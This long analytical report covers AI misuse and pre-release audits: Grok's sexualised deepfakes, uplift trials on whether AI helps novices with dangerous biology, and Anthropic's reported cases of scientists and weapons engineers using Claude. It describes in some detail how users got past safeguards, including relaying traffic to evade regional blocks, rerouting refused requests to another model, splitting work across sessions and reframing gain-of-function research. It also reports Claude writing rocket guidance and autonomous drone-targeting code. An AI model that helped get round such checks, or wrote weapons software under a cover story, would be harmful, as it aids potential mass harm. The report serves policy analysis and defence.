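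Victims can suffer serious and lasting harm. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image often remained available at its direct URL. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders use AI images of real children to groom and blackmail them.

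In the Grok case, the number of attempts matters most of the three factors in expected harm. Suppose users make a million sexualised images of real people a year without their consent, and each image does one unit of harm, for a total of a million units a year. Now suppose ten people a year try to build a biological weapon, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. That is one success every thousand years on average, so a success would have to do a billion units of harm to match the images. For a weapon that killed a million people, the two risks would be equal only if one death were as bad as a thousand images.

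These numbers are invented, and someone who assigned the weapon a slightly higher probability would get a very different answer. But analysts can count the images, while they have to guess every term for the weapon. Even an imperfect filter would prevent much of the harm from images, because most people who want a humiliating picture of a classmate or a politician will probably give up after a few refusals. The few people determined enough to build a weapon are more likely to get past a filter.

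Marginal risk is harder to estimate because apps that "nudify" photographs were available before Grok added its feature. According to the analysis of 5 January, Grok's hourly output was 84 times that of the five largest deepfake websites combined, so users who switched from those sites could account for only a small part of it. The comparison leaves out smaller apps and models that people run at home. The older sites' pictures may also be more explicit, but they would have to do 84 times as much harm per picture for the total harm to match Grok's. Grok's main effect was probably to bring in people who would never have looked for a specialised tool.

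### What a cheap test would have found

Testers would have needed only photographs of a few consenting adults and the requests that users were already typing, not a jailbreak or a false identity like the one the GTG-1002 hackers invented. An afternoon of testing would very likely have exposed the fault. The Grok case is therefore a much stronger argument for testing than the espionage campaign, in which honest security work looked the same as an attack.

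xAI hardly needed a test to learn about the problem, since the press had described it seven months before the peak. A rule that only required the company to complete a test would therefore probably have changed little. Requiring the feature to pass a test before release could have delayed it until xAI fixed the problem. Some fix was evidently feasible, because X announced one within two weeks of the outcry.

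A law requiring audits before deployment could have failed to cover this case if it applied only when a company trained a larger model. Grok had been able to generate images since August 2024, and the problem came from how X let people use that ability on other users' photographs.

An audit of the company might have given an earlier warning. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. An auditor could have seen, without testing the model, that such a small team could not review much abuse.

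### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Testing for images of child abuse is harder, because the test can itself be a crime. British law forbids creating, possessing or distributing such images, including those made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, explains in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers risk committing an offence if they inadvertently produce criminal imagery. The legal danger is greatest when a safeguard fails, because the model then produces the image. According to a UK government policy paper, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or verify that their remedies work.

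This obstacle explains at most part of the Grok episode. Over 99% of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample showed adults, and xAI could lawfully have tested the feature on photographs of consenting staff. A tester who saw Grok undress adults on request would have had good reason to worry about children too. But xAI could not have directly tested whether a fix protected children.

In November 2025, before the scandal, the British government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as bodies that ministers could authorise. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) extends the plan to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April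 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The Act lets a minister create the defence through regulations and authorise the people who may use it, but does not itself protect any outside tester. The government's factsheet of May 2026 describes this power but names no authorised organisation. In July, *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, noted that the Act was only partly in force and that other parts awaited further regulations. The published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also marks a related offence as not yet in force. That offence covers making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images, and includes a defence for Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

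Once it takes effect, the testing defence will permit tests but not require them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported, when ministers announced the plan, that some campaigners wanted developers to have a duty to use it. Without that duty, a company that prefers not to know what its model can produce may decline to test it.

### Whether enforcement was missing

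Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have not vigorously enforced existing ones. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, X must identify and reduce the risks that its service creates. X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok in these reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

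X had a similar duty in Britain, where the duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. British law therefore already required a check before a feature like this one was introduced, although it left the company to do the check itself.

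The argument is strongest for images of children, which were plainly illegal. The law on images of adults had gaps. Britain had legislated in 2025 to make creating intimate images of adults without their consent an offence, but ministers only announced on 12 January 2026 that they would bring the offence into force. Canadian legislators were still amending a bill that spring to cover "nearly nude" pictures, which would include many of Grok's.

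The main investigations have been slow. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulators' decisions, found on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. It announced its own tests of Grok on X for February and March. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The case remains open, and Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and consider X's reply before it can make a final one. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the new Act gives ministers a power to regulate illegal AI-generated content, which may bring companies such as xAI under regulation.

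On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a formal case to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had still not decided the case in early December, when a separate EU ban on nudification tools began to apply. A fine could reach 6% of X's annual worldwide turnover (To Vima, *EU launches probe into Musk's Grok AI over illegal content*). X is now contesting a €120 million fine in court, with the support of the US Justice Department, but that fine concerns other breaches, including deceptive blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

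In the United States, the response has come largely from states, cities and private plaintiffs. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and on 23 January 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop the sexual deepfakes. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over abuse images that a Grok user made from pictures of them, and Baltimore sued under consumer protection law. Canada's privacy commissioner has gone further than the British and European regulators, finding in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law.

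Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted much faster, blocking Grok in January and restoring access within about three weeks. Malaysia lifted its block after X added safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The blocks may have helped, but X was under pressure from many countries at once, and some of the changes might have come anyway. Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service, though its officials described a "high bar" for doing so (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*).

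Vergnolle is right that ignorance of the risk was not the main problem and that existing law already covered much of the harm. But CCDH estimates that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, and neither Ofcom nor the Commission has reached a decision after more than ten months. A release gate would have made the company wait while somebody checked the feature. It would still have needed a regulator willing to enforce it and a clear rule about which features it covered, since X left Grok out of all three risk reports it was already required to write.

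## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

Researchers run uplift studies to find out whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, so that they have an answer before anyone succeeds. In these studies, people with little or no laboratory training attempt a safe substitute for the real work.

These studies concern lone novices who try to make a known biological weapon. Their main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI mainly gives a lone actor information and troubleshooting advice, and that the actor still has to do the physical work. Trained scientists already have this skill, so they pose a separate threat that requires separate tests.

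### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

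The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Nobody taught them to use the equipment, but they could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

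The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some of the individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing outside the body), 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, leaving out dropouts can bias the comparison if AI affected who stayed. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

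Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the comparison group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A small lead at the start of a task can therefore carry through to the end.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

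The researchers chose a sample of about 150, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (roughly 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (roughly 31) would finish. Far fewer did, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the trial is compatible with AI cutting it to about 1.6%, which would be a serious hindrance, or raising it to about 17%, which would more than double the number of novices who succeed.

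A result is significant at the usual 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than one time in twenty. Since the internet group had five successes, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach that level on the test Hong and colleagues used. With 12, more than twice the internet group's total, the paper would still have had to report "no significant difference".

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues estimated that their trial's power was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% for a tripling of the odds.

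They also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, so that results from tasks many people completed could inform the estimate for tasks few completed. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true figure has a 95% chance of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

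These figures use far more information than a comparison of the nine people who finished, but the researchers added this analysis only because low completion rates had weakened the planned one. Such an analysis deserves less trust because researchers have more freedom to choose a method that gives a clear answer. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and very probably did not triple their chances.

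That was still less help than most experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

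After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so it is only a rough guide to the threat from novices. When the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants finished with AI and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. They expected a 7% completion rate with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026.

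### Written plans and computer tasks

In most other trials, participants only write a document or answer questions on a screen, which makes the trials cheaper and safer. The early ones found little evidence that AI helps. According to Chan and colleagues, an OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, and the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

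The results changed in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In its comparison of such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, a less capable model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

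This trial was part of the evidence behind the stricter safeguards Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic called the step precautionary because, based on its evaluations, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. The evidence was thin, since one or two unusually good or bad plans can shift the average considerably in groups of eight to ten, and a plan with two and a half times the marks isn't two and a half times as likely to work. But Anthropic was deciding whether it could rule out a danger, and even a small trial with a worrying result is relevant to that decision.

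A larger computer-based ("in silico") study found a bigger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on some tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which participants in the laboratory trial could also use. Older models therefore cannot explain why the laboratory trial found a much smaller effect.

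In November 2026, the developer Reflection tested its Beam model before an open release. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Comparing Beam with an existing model is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk, but it can't by itself show whether either model is more useful than a search engine. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. Given those weaknesses, Reflection should have concluded only that the trial was inconclusive.

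| Trial | Participants | What they did | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's test of Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Wrote a plan | Basic internet | Scored 2.53 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Solved problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Worked in a laboratory | Internet only | Completion rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) |
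| Reflection | Small sample | Wrote a plan | Kimi K3 | Inconclusive |

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing figures from different kinds of study. Ratios of marks, correct answers and people who finished the task are different quantities, and only the last involves participants making something. Earlier laboratory trials were too small to be informative. One with eight people found no evidence of uplift, and one with ten found a trend in favour of AI that could easily have been due to chance.

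### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why such a lead did not carry over to laboratory work.

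Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and then has to judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Anthropic saw a similar problem in 2026, when people tried to plan attacks with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the model made mistakes, such as figures wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that people who knew how to challenge the model caught errors that others carried forward.

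Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. With more practice, they might have got more help from the models, but people who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so the trial does not support this explanation.

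A lack of practical skill explains only part of the result. Cell culture was supposed to depend heavily on such skill, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it without a teacher. In another core task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. These were errors of analysis, which better models can correct. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make significantly fewer of them.

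According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues also cite, researchers overstate the barrier of practical skill, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. A novice might still be unable to follow accurate guidance, but the analysis is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds for the models of late 2026.

### Two thresholds and a release decision

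Anthropic's safety policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The participants in the laboratory trial nearly fit this description.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A novice trial provides almost no evidence about whether a model can do this. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists a recent change to this threshold, so judgements made before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

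Anthropic uses a combination of automated tests, uplift trials, attempts by experts to plan attacks with the model, and assessments by outsiders to judge whether a model has crossed either threshold. It has largely stopped trying to settle the question for the lower one. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed that threshold. It therefore treats its most capable models as if they have and gives them the corresponding safeguards, such as classifiers and a rapid response to jailbreaks.

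Precaution is also a reasonable response to the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues published their results about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. A company that treated "no significant difference" as proof of safety might have removed those safeguards, although the data were compatible with AI more than doubling the number of novices who finish. The drawback is that classifiers also block some legitimate biologists.

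It is now harder to judge whether a model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, than the lower one. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain". When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

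Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The stated reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2, including few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested the model before release.

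Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic already treated less capable models as having passed the lower threshold, so it had to decide only whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher one, and it again decided that the model had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from exercises in which teams wrote research reports with the model's help. Graders never rated a report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another.

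The model was therefore saving teams much more time, but their plans remained poor. Anthropic's definition concerns replacing rare expertise, so saving time matters little unless quality also improves. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not specified what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before someone exploited it. The first complaint matters especially for an independent audit, because without a stated number an auditor can check that the company considered the evidence but not that it reached the right answer.

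These judgements have affected who can use which model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 expanded biology safeguards, although it had judged both to be below the higher threshold. Its decisions therefore depend less on exactly where the threshold lies than the policy might suggest.

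### Trials as a requirement for release

An audit that depended on laboratory trials would be too slow for the industry's current schedule. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers writes that a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial needed a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session. Participants received new models from the three companies as they were released, but GPT-5 arrived with only about two weeks of the trial left.

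The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used written test of biology skills. The researcher considers skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, to be scarcer than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so giving the same participants another model to use would add little. Measuring each model's effect separately would require more participants, because each comparison needs enough people of its own. For a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a standard calculation requires about 350 people in each group, for a total more than four times the trial's. Tracking progress through intermediate steps would reduce the number needed, but it would measure something further from the finished product.

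If a rule allowed release whenever a trial found no statistically significant uplift, a developer could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people. A better rule would set a maximum tolerable uplift and require the upper end of the trial's uncertainty interval to fall below it. The 2025 trial would pass if the limit were a threefold increase and fail if it were a twofold one. A very small trial would almost always fail because it could not rule out a large uplift.

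METR's researcher proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick written tests that companies can run on every model between trials. Companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. This schedule would fit Anthropic's existing practice of sometimes omitting uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. But a trial may underestimate the danger, since attackers could become better at using a model than volunteers do in eight weeks, and other people may later build tools that make the model more useful. The researcher therefore wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

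The proposal also assumes that a developer can respond to bad trial results after release by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but it will not be able to tighten the safeguards on any model whose weights it has published.

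## Scientists and weapons engineers who concealed their purpose, 2026

A virologist who already runs a laboratory has the practical skill that novices lack, along with equipment, samples, colleagues and often state funding. An AI model might help such a person review the literature faster, plan better experiments or write a stronger grant application. Someone with a harmful aim would describe the work as ordinary science, as everyone else in the field does.

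Chan and colleagues expect state teams to gain less from AI, relative to what they can already do, because they start from a high level. But they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a team with specialists and advanced equipment. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. If it raises an expert team's chance by only a tenth, from 20% to 22%, the gain is two percentage points, or 200 times as much.

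In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, and six in which people used it for conventional weapons programmes. It believes that no private company had published evidence like the biological cases before. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

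### Five research projects

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic therefore investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

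The investigation led to a platform that provided access to AI models for dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many of them were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States to get around the regional block, and it used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider keeps no record of conversations. Refusals annoyed the customers, so the developers built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

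Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version of the fallback, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. They also added a pre-deployment test that sent prohibited requests through the service and failed if any reached Claude. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written outputs, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

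The second scientist was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also produce the knowledge and materials for a pandemic virus. Over several weeks, the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about the literature, study design and data analysis. All of them went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this subject. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

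In the third case, the much more capable Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental and statistical plans. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system. The user was one of more than a dozen customers of another reseller. The classifiers allowed the exchange because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge would also help someone strengthen one.

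The other two scientists worked on venoms and toxins, both with state support. One built an atlas of venom molecules and software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets linked to paralysis. The other redesigned toxins by computer and had Claude help write quarterly progress reports, telling it to keep the identity of some agents vague. The classifier hardly interfered with either project because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts in May, saying they were using Claude from places it does not serve.

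Press coverage made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. Volz's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and the subtitle of *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) both credit the company with blocking the work. Anthropic banned accounts, but its classifiers stopped the requests outright only in the chikungunya case, and that research continued anyway.

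Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not publish how many, so the search can't show how common worrying research is among these users, let alone weapons research.

### A rocket in Yemen and a drone swarm in Russia

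The weapons engineers' work is much harder to explain innocently. A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another set of missiles. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz concludes from the context that it was the Iran-backed Houthi militia.

The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write software that steers and stabilises a rocket in flight. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

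The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has not established whether the software was at fault, and it has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Claude evidently did work that would otherwise have needed programmers, but it's unclear how much closer this brought the group to a usable rocket. The ban may have come too late to have much effect, since the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

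In the Russian case, a small team that Anthropic believes were freelancers began building software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026. They designed it so that a drone could choose a target, including a person, and detonate without a human decision. They trained its target recognition on footage of combat in Ukraine and got as far as running code on real circuit boards. The team claimed to have money from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team had done only ordinary freelance work, so a review of those eight would have found nothing about weapons.

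A check of Claude before release might not have covered conventional weapons engineering. Anthropic developed new tests for it alongside its September report, and only recently added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. An earlier test would have shown that Claude was good at writing flight software, which makers of civilian drones also need.

### Reading intent in dual-use work

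The difficulty is greater in biology. An auditor testing Opus 5 before release could have found that it wrote a competent virology grant application, but the result would have been the same whether the eventual user was developing a vaccine or a weapon. Much of the danger depends on who is asking and why, which a capability test does not measure.

A request alone often doesn't show whether the person making it intends harm. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that refused to discuss dangerous venom would not have helped them.

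Even asking scientists about their purpose may not help, because they may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic cites this history to argue that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, and that more capable actors send plausible requests whose meaning becomes clear only in context. This is probably true, but applying it loosely is dangerous, because an innocent-looking request is not evidence of a hidden weapons programme, even if it is compatible with one.

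Weapons scientists are also presumably rare, so even a good classifier can't reliably identify them. Suppose 10,000 professional biologists use a model and ten of them work on weapons. If a classifier flags nine of those ten and only 5% of everyone else, it flags about 500 innocent people, and fewer than 2% of the users it flags work on weapons. This example is optimistic because it assumes the two groups send different requests. If the weapons scientists sent exactly the same requests as their colleagues, the classifier would flag both groups at the same rate.

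Investigators can learn more by looking at the account as well as the request. All five cases involved some attempt to get round Anthropic's controls. Hiding a location is weak evidence of guilt, though, because scientists in a country that Anthropic does not serve have to do it whatever they are working on. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, said that such concealment could indicate a secret programme or just scientists who want the best tools for their careers. The instruction to keep toxins vague in progress reports is stronger evidence, because a regional block gives nobody a reason to do that, but ordinary commercial or official secrecy could explain it.

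Experts drew very different conclusions from the same cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Koblentz considers it impossible to tell from the published cases whether the research was related to a weapons programme. He points out that all of the pathogens are current public health threats somewhere and that the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases.

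Koblentz's reading fits the evidence better. Weber reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, but he attributes a purpose to these scientists that Anthropic does not. Accounts of what the scientists proposed can also be wrong. Gounder writes that the orthopoxvirus project aimed to help the viruses evade immune defences, whereas Anthropic describes an application about weakening the viruses.

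To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would examine the scientist's publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Before release, nobody has used the model, so an auditor has none of this information. An AI company learns some of it later from conversations, and intelligence agencies may know the rest.

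An audit of Anthropic could still have found weaknesses in its controls. Auditors could have measured how quickly banned resellers return, which turned out to be within days. They could have learned that the biology classifier was aimed at novices and known agents, and asked what Anthropic planned to do about experts. They could also have asked how Anthropic would notice misuse by customers whose conversations it does not keep.

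Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a partial answer to this last problem. The arrangement is due to reach business customers in stages from the autumn of 2026. The customer stores the conversations on its own cloud infrastructure, where Anthropic's system can still detect misuse. By default, the customer does any human review. This may suit a hospital or a bank, but it would let a customer that was secretly reselling access review its own conversations.

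### Trusted access for biology

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". The argument follows from the toxin cases. If a classifier cannot distinguish a drug designer from a weapons designer, any setting strict enough to block the weapons designer will also block the drug designer. The company therefore has to find out who the user is and where they work, and keep enough records to notice misuse.

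Anthropic's safeguards also affected people with legitimate purposes. When the company launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology queries to Opus 5, a weaker model. It accepted a high rate of false alarms because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. According to Anthropic, an update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Professional research queries in subjects such as virology and toxicology still went to Opus 5.

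Professionals who want more access can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers the Mythos models with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic developed this access with the US government, and in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organisation and what they plan to do, and directs those doing frontier research to a separate, more capable model, GPT-Rosalind.

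These checks can establish that someone is a real scientist but not that their purpose is good. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution and might well have passed a check of identity and profession. Any refusal would probably have been based on the country or the institution's ties. A Biopreparat employee who sincerely believed the work was defensive would also have passed an interview. Chan and colleagues warn in particular that safeguards on the model are less effective against insiders, who already have authorisation. But trusted access gives the company a named person whose access it can revoke, and it denies the model to anyone who can't risk giving a real name.

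The restriction also covers only what the company places behind it. Fable 5's blocked biology questions went to Opus 5, the same model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application. Restricting the best model therefore makes sense only if that model is considerably more useful to a weapons scientist than the next best. Anthropic maintains that it is, and that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. The company has since expanded the biology safeguards on Opus 5.5, which suggests it no longer considers the old safeguards sufficient for the weaker tier.

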